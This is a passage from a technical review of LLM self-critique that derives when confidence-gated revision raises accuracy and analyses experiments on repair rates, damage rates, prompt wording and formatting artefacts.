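A critique pass can also fail to raise accuracy when the confidence score identifies errors perfectly. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) gives the example of a score that flags every error and no right answer, so its AUROC is 1. If the model replaces each error with another error, s is zero and accuracy stays the same despite the extra computation.

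In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked models' claims against databases and gave the model the correct value whenever a check failed. With this external feedback, the models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the checker caught. The checker missed most errors about formation energies, the energy changes when compounds form from their elements. The researchers therefore added a detector that flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed, though it did not give the model the correct value.

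The share of formation-energy errors caught rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed flat or got worse. When the models regenerated flagged answers, only 46% of the new answers were right. Polat and colleagues attribute this partly to missing knowledge, since a model that never learned a value tends to produce another wrong one. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the detector was also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. It flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers.

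### Revising only low-confidence answers

Gated revision tries to protect right answers by revising only those with confidence below a cutoff. Let T_w be the share of wrong answers below the cutoff and T_c the share of right answers below it. The change in accuracy becomes

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,T_w\,r - a\,T_c\,d$$

where r and d now apply only to the answers that go to revision. Rearranging gives the condition for a gain:

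$$\frac{T_w}{T_c} > \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a\,d}{(1-a)\,r}$$

This form comes from *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026). If the cutoff catches every answer, both shares equal 1, and the condition becomes the one for revising everything. Polat and colleagues independently derived an equivalent formula. For molecular formulas, 22% of the original answers were wrong, the checker caught 82% of the errors, and the models repaired 97% of the errors it caught. If the repairs did no damage, 4.5% of the answers should still have been wrong, and 4% were.

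One of Chen and colleagues' worked examples contains a mistake. For a = 0.70, r = 0.40 and d = 0.90, they print λ = 2.10, but the formula gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.70 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.40} = 5.25$$

The printed value comes from leaving r out of the denominator. The conclusion that revising every answer would lower accuracy still holds, but a gate has to be much more selective than 2.10 implies. It must flag wrong answers at more than five times the rate it flags right ones.

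Another of their examples, with a = 0.74, r = 0.28 and d = 0.96, correctly gives λ = 9.76. They assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with an AUROC of 0.80. Under that assumption, even the best cutoff raises accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### How much discrimination is enough

A constructed example shows how quickly the requirement rises with accuracy. Assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the centres of the curves are D standard deviations apart. Then

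$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.750 corresponds to D = 0.954. Set the cutoff so that it catches 5% of the right answers, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations below their centre. The share of wrong answers it catches is

$$T_w = \Phi(D - 1.645) = \Phi(-0.691) \approx 24.5\%$$

Suppose the model replaces every answer the cutoff catches, so d = 1, and its replacements for wrong answers are right 30% of the time. If its first answers are 50% accurate, accuracy changes by 0.5 × 0.245 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.05, a gain of about 1.2 points. With an AUROC of 0.655, the same kind of cutoff catches only 14.0% of the wrong answers, and accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

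These two AUROC values are the averages for the best and worst subject groups in Cacioli's Atlas. The gap between domains therefore determines whether revision helps in this example, but not when accuracy is higher.

| First-answer accuracy | Change at AUROC 0.750 | Change at AUROC 0.655 | Best change with any cutoff at AUROC 0.750 | AUROC needed for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0.74 |
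| 70% | −1.3 | −2.2 | +0.1 | 0.84 |
| 90% | −3.8 | −4.1 | under +0.001 | 0.96 |

At 90% accuracy, losing 5% of the right answers means losing 4.5 answers in every 100, while the model repairs fewer than one wrong answer. A stricter cutoff avoids this net loss but leaves almost no gain. The best cutoff for an AUROC of 0.750 flags about one in 1,000 wrong answers and one in 38,000 right answers, for a net gain of about six right answers per million questions.

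The last column of the table shows the lowest AUROC at which some cutoff raises accuracy by at least one point. Chen and colleagues call this the calibration floor, a misleading name because AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. They require a minimum gain because, with equal-spread normal curves, any AUROC above 0.5 satisfies the condition on T_w/T_c if the cutoff is strict enough, even when it catches almost no errors. If (1 − a)r is below one point, even perfect discrimination can't produce the required gain.

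Several of the AUROC floors computed from experiments with small open models were between 0.71 and 0.84. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Because these ranges overlap, small differences in initial accuracy, or in how often critique repairs wrong answers or damages right ones, determine whether a critique pass raises accuracy with current confidence signals.

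Assuming that a model replaces every flagged answer is pessimistic. If the critique kept 80% of the right answers and still repaired 30% of the wrong ones, the damage rate d would fall to 0.2, and the loss at 90% accuracy would shrink from 3.8 points to 0.2 points. But the model has low confidence in the right answers below a cutoff, so it may be especially likely to change them. A damage rate measured over all answers could therefore underestimate the damage in a gated system.

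The normal curves are also an approximation. Real confidence ratings cluster at a few values, so a very strict cutoff may not be available. AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, so two signals with the same AUROC can catch different shares of wrong answers at the cutoff in use. Chen and colleagues used the normal approximation on two tasks and got a floor of about 0.002, which almost any signal would pass, but both tasks failed when the team measured the gain at each cutoff directly. With enough labelled answers, this direct measurement is safer than using AUROC.

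A small number of errors also makes a gain hard to detect. Sethi points out that a gate that never changes a right answer to a wrong one can change at most as many outcomes as there were errors. In one of Sethi's comparisons, the gate could reach only four errors, but the significance test needed six changed outcomes, so even a perfect gate would not have produced a significant result.

### What calibration adds

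A gate can work with badly calibrated ratings because only their order matters. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) makes this point about measures of selective prediction, where a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Changing the ratings without changing their order also leaves T_w and T_c the same, provided the cutoff is adjusted to match. Model B in the comparison of ECE and AUROC is poorly calibrated, but a cutoff of 80% would select all of its errors and nothing else.

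Good calibration isn't sufficient for a gain either. The perfectly calibrated Model A rated every answer 90%, so any cutoff selects all of its answers or none, and a gate can't improve on the better of those two choices. Even perfect calibration and perfect discrimination together produce no gain if every replacement answer is wrong.

Calibration becomes useful when someone has to choose a cutoff without labelled answers. Take a group of answers of which a share p is right. Revising them changes the group's accuracy by (1 − p)r − pd, so revision pays when

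$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

This is the earlier break-even accuracy applied to a group of answers with similar confidence. Sethi gives an equivalent rule using the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and adds that the expected gain should justify the extra computation.

If the ratings are calibrated, each rating is an estimate of p. A user who knows r and d can then set the cutoff at r/(r + d) without finding out which of the new answers are right. In the constructed example, this cutoff is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Models that rate most of their answers between 80% and 100% would rarely give a rating below it.

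If r and d are accurate at each confidence level, this rule won't lower accuracy on average, because it revises only the groups where revision is expected to raise accuracy. It would revise none of Model A's answers. Calibration therefore protects against a harmful cutoff, but the size of the gain still depends on discrimination and knowledge.

The ten-answer example from the section on measurement shows how poor calibration can lead to revisions that lower accuracy. Suppose r = 0.4 and d = 0.5, so the cutoff is 44%. The rule calls for revising the four answers rated 40%, but half of them are right, so revising them lowers the group's expected accuracy by 5 points. Labelled answers would have shown that the group's true accuracy was above the cutoff.

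A similar problem can arise when someone uses the same cutoff in another domain. If a model's ratings are accurate in history but 20 points too high in chemistry, a 60% rating means a 60% chance of being right in history but only a 40% chance in chemistry. With a cutoff of 44%, the system would not revise those chemistry answers, even though revising them would raise accuracy. This could happen even if AUROC were identical in the two domains.

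Even if the model is calibrated in both domains, the cutoff may not transfer, because the repair rate r and the damage rate d can change too. Reitich tested this kind of transfer with arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. Mistral solved each problem, then solved it again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. The same formula applies, although this isn't self-critique. Reitich estimated r and d from two sets of problems and used them to predict Mistral's final accuracy on a third.

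Predictions from a single pair of rates were off by an average of 0.8 points when all the levels appeared in equal numbers, but by 7.1 points when the test contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the larger error to about 3.8 points. A developer who moves a gate to a new domain should therefore check the rates there as well as the calibration.

### Revising more than once

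If one round of revision helps, it is natural to try another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if r and d stay the same in every round. Accuracy after round t consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that the model repairs:

$$a_t = (1-d)\,a_{t-1} + r\,(1-a_{t-1}) = r + (1-r-d)\,a_{t-1}$$

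Let a* = r/(r + d). At that accuracy, repairs and damage cancel, so another round changes nothing. Subtracting a* from both sides gives

$$a_t - a^* = (1-r-d)\,(a_{t-1} - a^*)$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from a* by 1 − r − d. After t rounds,

$$a_t = a^* + (1-r-d)^t\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

where a₀ is first-answer accuracy. If 1 − r − d lies between 0 and 1, accuracy moves steadily towards a*, whatever its starting point. This holds when the model is more likely to keep a right answer than to repair a wrong one, as Yang and colleagues report that models usually are.

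The value a*, which they call an upper bound, is one only for a model that starts below it. For the two GPT models in the earlier table, a* is about 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo would rise from 81.3% to 84.0% after one round and 85.7% after two, while GPT-4 Turbo would fall from 93.6% to 92.1% and then 91.1%. With enough rounds, both would end near 88%. The values beyond the first round are extrapolations from a single measured round.

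Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets over five rounds of revision, and its predictions closely matched the results. They also set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100% by choosing which first answers to give it, and its accuracy moved to the same final value each time. But in each round the models received only the question and their latest answer, so the findings may not apply to procedures that keep a record of earlier critiques.

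If the damage rate is zero, the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. Yang and colleagues created this case with external feedback, using the correct answers to stop revision once the model was right. Even then, accuracy can reach 100% only if the model has some chance of repairing every error.

The assumption of constant rates is doubtful when some errors are much harder to repair than others. Suppose half of a model's errors each have a 60% chance of being repaired in each round, and the other half can't be repaired. The model repairs 30% of its errors in the first round but only 17% of the remaining errors in the second, because most of those can't be repaired.

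Other experiments suggest the damage rate can change too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that early rounds fixed errors in open-ended answers but later rounds broke correct ones at an increasing rate, while multiple-choice answers rarely changed. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models got worse at checking their answers over successive rounds, and their revisions broke more answers than they fixed. A forecast based on the first round could therefore be too optimistic, especially for open-ended tasks.

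## Experiments on confidence, error detection and revision

Whether self-critique helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones, and these rates have to be measured in experiments. The argument over them began in 2023, when Huang and colleagues reran self-correction procedures that other researchers had reported as successful.

### Revision with and without the correct labels

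Each test consisted of an answer, written feedback and a revised answer, with up to two rounds of review. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

Huang and colleagues ran it both with the correct labels deciding when to stop, as in the earlier studies, and without them.

| Accuracy | First answer | Up to two rounds, with correct labels | Two rounds, without labels |
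|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With labels, accuracy rose every time. Without them, it fell every time.

Most of the largest gain with labels, 13.9 points for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, could have come from the labels ruling out wrong options. Replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options, and stopping when the labels showed a guess was correct, would work almost as well. With four options left, a quarter of the first retries would succeed, and so would a third of the second retries. That would fix half of the errors and bring accuracy to 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

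Two other models got worse without labels. GPT-4-Turbo lost 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, a difference of only two or three answers in a sample of 200 questions. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the maths problems. Its revisions more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. It changed its answer more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the wrong options tend to look relevant, so a prompt that hints at a mistake can push the model towards one of them.

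Huang and colleagues also traced one of the gains reported for Self-Refine to a vague first prompt. The task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision had raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt hadn't clearly told the model to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, first drafts included 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%.

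### Temperature and wording

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) responds to the earlier experiment and attributes much of the harm to its temperature setting and the wording of its review prompt.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. Suppose a model reviews a right answer and gives the verdict "correct" a probability of 90%. At temperature zero it approves the answer, but at temperature 1 it rejects the answer one time in ten. This matters most when the verdict comes before the reasons, because the model then writes reasons to support whichever verdict it picked. GPT-3.5 tended to write its verdict first, and revision helped it less as the temperature rose. GPT-4-Turbo tended to reason first, and temperature made little difference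 to it.

Temperature can't be the whole explanation, though. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, which they ran at zero, also lost accuracy.

The wording seems to matter more. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4-Turbo on CommonSenseQA at temperature zero, so their results after one round of review can be compared fairly directly.

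| What the review prompt asked for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Find problems with the answer | 84.1% | 73.6% |
| Assume the answer could be correct or incorrect, and report serious problems | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Verify whether this is the most appropriate answer | 84.1% | 84.6% |

The middle row comes from Huang and colleagues and is based on only 200 questions. The other two come from Liu and colleagues. Averaged over six question sets, their neutral wording raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points for each of four models. The instruction to find problems lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for GPT-3.5, 8.6 for GPT-4-Turbo and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, although Mistral 7B gained slightly. Neutral wording doesn't prevent losses in every model. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA dropped from 64% to 24% in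 one round.

The small gains under neutral wording may not involve much error detection. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning, it got 75.35% right. A review in which it reasoned before giving its verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when it reasoned in its first answer and had no review. The review may have helped only by adding the reasoning missing from the first answer.

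The two papers differ less in their results than in their titles. A prompt that presumes a mistake makes the answers much worse, while a prompt without that presumption has almost no effect. Neither team measured confidence, so the experiments can't show whether the models revised the answers they were unsure of.

### What stated confidence predicted

In an April 2026 experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions. The model wrote a short answer and chose one of the ten confidence classes, without reasoning. In a separate prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". In a third prompt, they repeated the question, the answer and the verdict, and asked what the model now believed the correct answer was. They kept the temperature at zero throughout, so random sampling couldn't explain a changed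 answer.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The paper uses terms from signal detection and treats a right answer as the signal, so a "false alarm" is a wrong answer that the model endorsed, and a "correct rejection" is a wrong answer that it rejected.

Gemma's stated confidence was a good predictor of whether it would endorse an answer. A statistical model that used only the answer's token probability predicted this with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.832. Among wrong answers alone, which are the case that matters for self-critique, token probability did no better than chance (0.481), but stated confidence still reached 0.737. Gemma's rating therefore gave some indication of whether it would notice its own errors.

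Whether Gemma revised an answer depended strongly on its verdict. It changed about 98% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of those it had endorsed.

Confidence was no longer useful for predicting whether a revision would succeed. Of the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third became right, and the confidence rating predicted which ones with an AUROC of only 0.524. The strength of the yes-or-no verdict scored 0.531, and a combination of token probability, confidence and verdict strength scored 0.475.

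Kumaran and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the line break after its answer. The probe predicted successful changes with an AUROC of 0.614, which they take as evidence that the model has some information about whether it can fix an error. The improvement over chance is real but small. A control using only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether the final answer was right, though possibly on a different set of answers. Some of the probe's advantage over chance could come from detecting topics where second attempts tend to succeed.

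The researchers repeated the replace-and-restore test from the work on confidence ratings to see whether the stored signal influences the verdict. Restoring the line break's activation recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But erasing only that activation had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

### Checking the gain against the formula

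The paper doesn't give Gemma's repair and damage rates on the trivia questions, but its significance test reveals them approximately. McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions, uses the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

where b is the number of wrong answers that became right and c is the number of right answers that became wrong. A gain of 3.7 points on 7,227 questions means that b − c is about 267. The reported statistic is 202.3, so b + c must be about 352. That gives roughly 310 repairs and 43 spoiled answers, or a repair rate of 17.5% and a damage rate of 0.8%. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives

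$$0.245 \times 0.175 - 0.755 \times 0.008 \approx 0.037$$

This has to match the reported gain, since the rates were calculated from it. The success rate provides an independent check. If Gemma corrected 310 of the 856 wrong answers it changed, its success rate was 36%, slightly more than the third that the paper reports.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 trivia questions, and with Gemma on MNLI, where the model classifies pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). On MNLI, Gemma hardly ever changed an answer unless its first answer was "neutral", so they analysed those 3,395 pairs separately. For both tests, they report enough detail about each type of verdict to calculate the repairs and losses directly.

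| | Gemma, trivia | Qwen, trivia | Gemma, MNLI "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| Wrong answers changed | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Share of those changes that succeeded | 36% | 27% | 89% |
| Repair rate | 17.5% | 14% | 43% |
| Damage rate | 0.8% | 2% | 18% |
| Break-even accuracy | 96% | 88% | 70% |
| Change in accuracy | +3.7 points | +4.7 points | +6.7 points |

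For Qwen, the reported rates imply that about 203 wrong answers were corrected and 40 correct answers were made wrong, a gain of 4.7 points. On the MNLI pairs, they imply about 593 answers corrected and 367 made wrong, a gain of 6.7 points. Both gains match the published results. The gain over all 9,888 MNLI pairs was only 2.3 points, and nearly all of it came from the "neutral" pairs.

The MNLI result fits poorly with the claim that critique helps where confidence is informative. On those pairs, stated confidence was barely related to Gemma's verdict (AUROC 0.534). Among the answers it endorsed, its average confidence was higher on the wrong ones (61%) than on the right ones (57%). Yet its accuracy rose more than it did on trivia, where confidence was much more informative.

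Accuracy rose because, when Gemma rejected an incorrect "neutral", it chose the right one of the two remaining labels 89% of the time. If it had picked at random, it would have made about 330 repairs against 367 losses, and accuracy would have fallen by about a point. Gemma's knowledge of the right answer made up for its poor choice of which answers to revise, but only because its first-answer accuracy was low enough. At 80% first-answer accuracy, the same repair and damage rates would have lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

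The table also shows that a better confidence rating could have added little on trivia. Even a perfect gate, one that blocked every harmful change and no helpful one, would have raised Gemma's gain only from 3.7 to about 4.3 points. On MNLI, a perfect gate would have saved nearly 11 points, but the ratings there gave almost no information about which changes to block.

On all three tests, stated confidence failed to predict which changes to wrong answers would correct them, with AUROC values between 0.524 and 0.528. The probe did better on Qwen (0.679) and much better on MNLI (0.862). However, a probe trained on Gemma's trivia answers scored 0.547 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on trivia. The probe therefore doesn't seem to detect a general ability to fix errors, and a developer would have to train a new one for each task.

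Some of the trivia gains may come from letting the model reason before answering, since the first prompt forbade reasoning and the last one didn't. Kumaran and colleagues report that the second answers were typically long and often contained reasoning, which is why they used GPT-4o to grade them. Reasoning before answering also seems to have improved GPT-3.5's results on CommonSenseQA. A control in which Gemma answered the question again, with reasoning allowed but without seeing its first answer, would have settled this. The objection applies less to the experiment's main finding, because Gemma gave its verdict before it wrote the second answer.

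### Holding on to an answer and giving in to criticism

Gemma's tendency to endorse its own wrong answers looks like the bias towards already chosen answers that Kumaran's group had reported. To test whether it mattered that the answers were Gemma's own, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three kinds of wrong answer to each of 1,929 of the questions, then asked Gemma to judge "the candidate's answer".

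| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma endorsed |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible alternative | 31% |
| Related to the topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

The paper says in one place that the tendency to endorse answers is specific to the model's own, and in another that it results from how hard the answer is to judge. The second explanation fits the design better. Gemma's own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while the invented ones cover all 1,929 questions, most of which it could answer. A false answer is much easier to reject when you know the true one. Consistent with this, when Gemma replaced an invented answer, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time. A fair test of whether Gemma favours its own answers would compare how often it endorses its own wrong answers and invented ones, using only the questions it got wrong.

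In the results on prompt wording, Gemma left most of its mistakes unchanged after a fairly neutral request. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo showed the opposite weakness, abandoning many correct answers when told to find problems. In both cases, how many answers a model reconsiders depends heavily on something other than whether they are correct.

### Telling the model to consult its confidence

One remedy is to have the model decide whether to revise its answer based on its own confidence. Li, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Confidence Matters* (2024), with a review prompt that included the instruction "If you are confident about your answer, maintain your answer. Otherwise, update your answer." If the reviewed answer differed from the original, they prompted the model again to check both and give the best one.

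Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 77.1% with the confidence instruction, and to 78.5% after the model made a final choice between two answers. The instruction accounts for 2.2 points of the gain, and the final choice, which is a different procedure, accounts for the other 1.4. Chen and colleagues credit the instruction with all 3.6 points.

OpenAI retired that version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Chen and colleagues instead ran the published prompts on 400 GSM8K problems, using two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

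| Accuracy | First answer | After the confidence instruction | After the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (original study) | 74.9% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

Neither Qwen model gained accuracy, but the original result could still be right. The Qwen models started with fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil, so the same rates of fixing and spoiling answers could raise GPT-3.5's accuracy and lower Qwen's.

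Part of the loss also came from errors in extracting answers rather than from changed answers. The prompts asked for the final answer between pairs of hash signs, which the Qwen models also often use for headings, so the program that extracted the answers could not read some of them. When Chen and colleagues counted only problems where the program could read both answers, revision made no difference for the smaller model and added half a point for the larger one.

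Even a clear success would not have shown that the model was using its confidence, because the experiment doesn't compare the answers the model kept to any measured confidence rating. The instruction mentions confidence, but it could work simply by telling the model that it may keep its answer.

### Changed answers and repaired formatting

The trouble with hash signs was a small example of a problem that Chen and colleagues consider general. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and on 15 of them it runs out of space before it writes its final letter. The grading program finds no answer and marks all 15 wrong. When the model revises those 15 responses, it writes shorter ones that all state a letter, and ten are correct. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points even though the model never found a mistake.

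To separate such effects, they split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{changed}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The first term covers questions where the program could read both answers. It equals the share of questions where revision corrected a wrong answer minus the share where it made a right answer wrong. Δ<sub>recovered</sub> is the share of questions where only the revised answer was readable and it was right. Δ<sub>lost</sub> is negative and covers questions where the first answer was right but the revised answer was unreadable.

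They applied this to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. The models were four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 4 12B. The tasks included maths, programming, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the models are small by current standards.

| Change in points | Total | From changed answers | From formatting |
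|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen 4B, competition maths | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Gemma 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen 4B, trivia | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2B, school science | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 |

Almost none of the gains from self-critique on MMLU came from changing a readable answer. The totals alone therefore give the misleading impression that self-critique works well on MMLU and badly on school science. For Qwen 2B, revision made the readable answers worse on both tests, but formatting hid this on one of them. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the formatting effect was typically 5.5 points larger than the effect of changed answers.

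On trivia, by contrast, Qwen 4B gained 3.0 points from changing readable answers, close to the 3.7 points that Gemma 3 gained in Kumaran's experiment. Qwen was allowed to reason in its first answer, so this gain, at least, can't be explained by the model being allowed to reason only later.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this split. When an unreadable answer becomes a readable right one, the model may have only fixed the format, or it may also have changed its answer. They therefore ran a forced-format control. They kept the reasoning the model had written for its first and revised answers, added the words "Final answer (a single letter):", and restricted the output to a valid letter, or to a number for maths problems. This made every answer readable, so any remaining change in accuracy had to come from the answers themselves.

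On MMLU, this cut the gain of Qwen 9B from 14.5 to 5.3 points and that of Qwen 4B from 10.5 to 4.8. For the 0.8B model, a gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 1.7. Chen and colleagues measure how far the control moved each total towards the estimate for changed answers alone:

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{forced}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}|}{|\Delta - \Delta_{\text{changed}}|}$$

The figure for Qwen 9B on MMLU is 67%. The median was 71% among combinations where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. The paper reports eight such combinations, but its table contains six, and 71% is the median of those six.

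About five points of gain remained for the two larger Qwen models on MMLU, so formatting doesn't fully explain their improvement. Perhaps when a first answer broke off mid-reasoning, the letter the model was forced to give was partly a guess, and revision let it finish its reasoning. That improvement would be real, but it would come from extra room to write, and a higher length limit on the first answer might have worked just as well.

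Another piece of evidence in the paper is weaker than presented. Eight of the combinations had been run with earlier prompts that often led to cut-off answers, and the paper reports that in every case the total tracked the formatting effect far more closely than it tracked changed answers. The figures for the smallest model on school science don't support this. Between the old and new prompts, its total fell from +0.7 to −4.0 points, while the formatting effect rose from −3.7 to +0.7. With the old prompts, formatting accounts for only 12.3 of the 21.3 points that Qwen 2B lost on GSM8K.

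Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, through a free online service. Revision appeared to add between 8 and 27.5 points, but none of that gain came from changes to readable answers. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, which is too many to draw firm conclusions about how these models revise, so the test mainly shows that the measurement problem persists in larger models.

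### Whether a gate could have helped

For 25 of the combinations, Chen and colleagues set aside half the questions and tested whether a confidence cutoff could have picked out the answers worth revising. They counted only readable answers and required a gain of at least one point.

On maths and multiple-choice questions, the smallest models (0.8B and 2B) changed between 4.5% and 20% of their readable answers, and in five of six cases the changes did more harm than good. A gate that stopped the harmful changes would have helped, but none of the five confidence signals the team tried was good enough to serve as one. The best signal in each case had an AUROC between 0.517 and 0.788.

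The larger models, 4B and 9B, had better signals in some cases but changed at most about 3% of their readable answers on the same kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues calculated how much a perfect selector, which always keeps the better of the original and revised answers, would gain over the better of revising everything and revising nothing. The gain was no more than 3.6 points in any combination, even at the top of the confidence intervals, and no rating could gain more from these revisions.

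Only Qwen 9B on trivia had both a usable signal and something to gain from revision, and it barely qualified. Its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.767, above the estimated minimum of 0.710, and the best cutoff would have added 2.0 points on the held-out questions. But finding that cutoff requires the held-out labels, and the team had picked P(True) because it was the best of five signals. Their original plan, fixed in advance, used token probability with a cutoff chosen on the other half of the questions. It gained half a point, not significantly more than revising the same number of answers at random.

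The preprint also contains the most direct test here of whether confidence quality predicts the value of revision. For each of the 25 combinations, Chen and colleagues used AUROC, first-answer accuracy, and the repair and damage rates to predict the largest gain that a gate could achieve on the held-out questions. The predictions were off by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.62 for predictions from first-answer accuracy alone and 0.70 for always predicting the median gain. Chen and colleagues also used the method to predict whether each gain would reach one point. These predictions were right in 19 of 25 cases, compared with 17 for always answering "no", but they identified only three of the eight combinations where the gain did reach one point.

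That is a poor result, but the test was hard to do well on. The actual gains were all between 0 and 3.6 points, so a guess near zero would be close and hard to beat. The test also doesn't isolate confidence, because the predictions used the repair and damage rates too.

None of these experiments correlates confidence quality with the gain from self-critique across a range of domains. Kumaran's comes closest, since it measured both, but it covers only two tasks, and the larger gain came on the one where confidence was less informative. A proper test would run the same models on many subjects, keep the same number of answer options and the same freedom to reason before and after revision, and report AUROC, repair rate and damage rate for each subject. The models would also need to make many mistakes on those subjects, because otherwise there is almost no gain to predict.

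## Tasks where checking works although confidence ratings are poor

Self-critique can help even on the kinds of problems where models' confidence ratings are poor. In Cacioli's Atlas, formal reasoning was the subject group where ratings separated right answers from wrong ones least well. The largest gains that Stav and colleagues measured also came on a formal task, the SAT puzzles, where a second pass raised one model's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%.

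The contrast suggests that a model can use information in a critique that it leaves out of a quick rating. But the findings don't directly contradict each other, because neither study measured both the ratings and the effect of critique on the same problems.

### What a check adds

SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability. A very small puzzle has three variables, each true or false, and three conditions, called clauses:

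- x₁ is true or x₂ is true.
- x₁ is false or x₃ is true.
- x₂ is false or x₃ is false.

Suppose a model answers that all three variables are true. The first two clauses hold, but the third fails. Changing x₂ to false fixes the third clause, and the first still holds because x₁ is true. Checking each clause shows that the answer is wrong, which clause fails, and how to fix it. With 50 variables there are more than 10¹⁵ possible answers, but checking one takes only one step per clause.

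A model that rates its answer immediately can use only what its activations contain when it finishes answering, and they may not contain whether the answer satisfies the puzzle's third clause. Writing out the check puts that result into the text, where the model can use it. The check requires no outside information because the puzzle's clauses determine whether the answer is right.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap between solving a problem and checking a solution from the factual gap between recalling a name and recognising it. A model reviewing the answer "James Monroe" has to rely on the knowledge that produced it, or on related knowledge such as when Monroe took office, because there are no separate conditions to check the name against.

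A confidence rating given after a critique can't be used to decide whether the critique is worth running. A model that has just found a broken clause would presumably give its answer a very low rating. One could cite this as a link between confidence and critique, but the low rating results from the critique itself.

### Repairs and damage on SAT and BBEH

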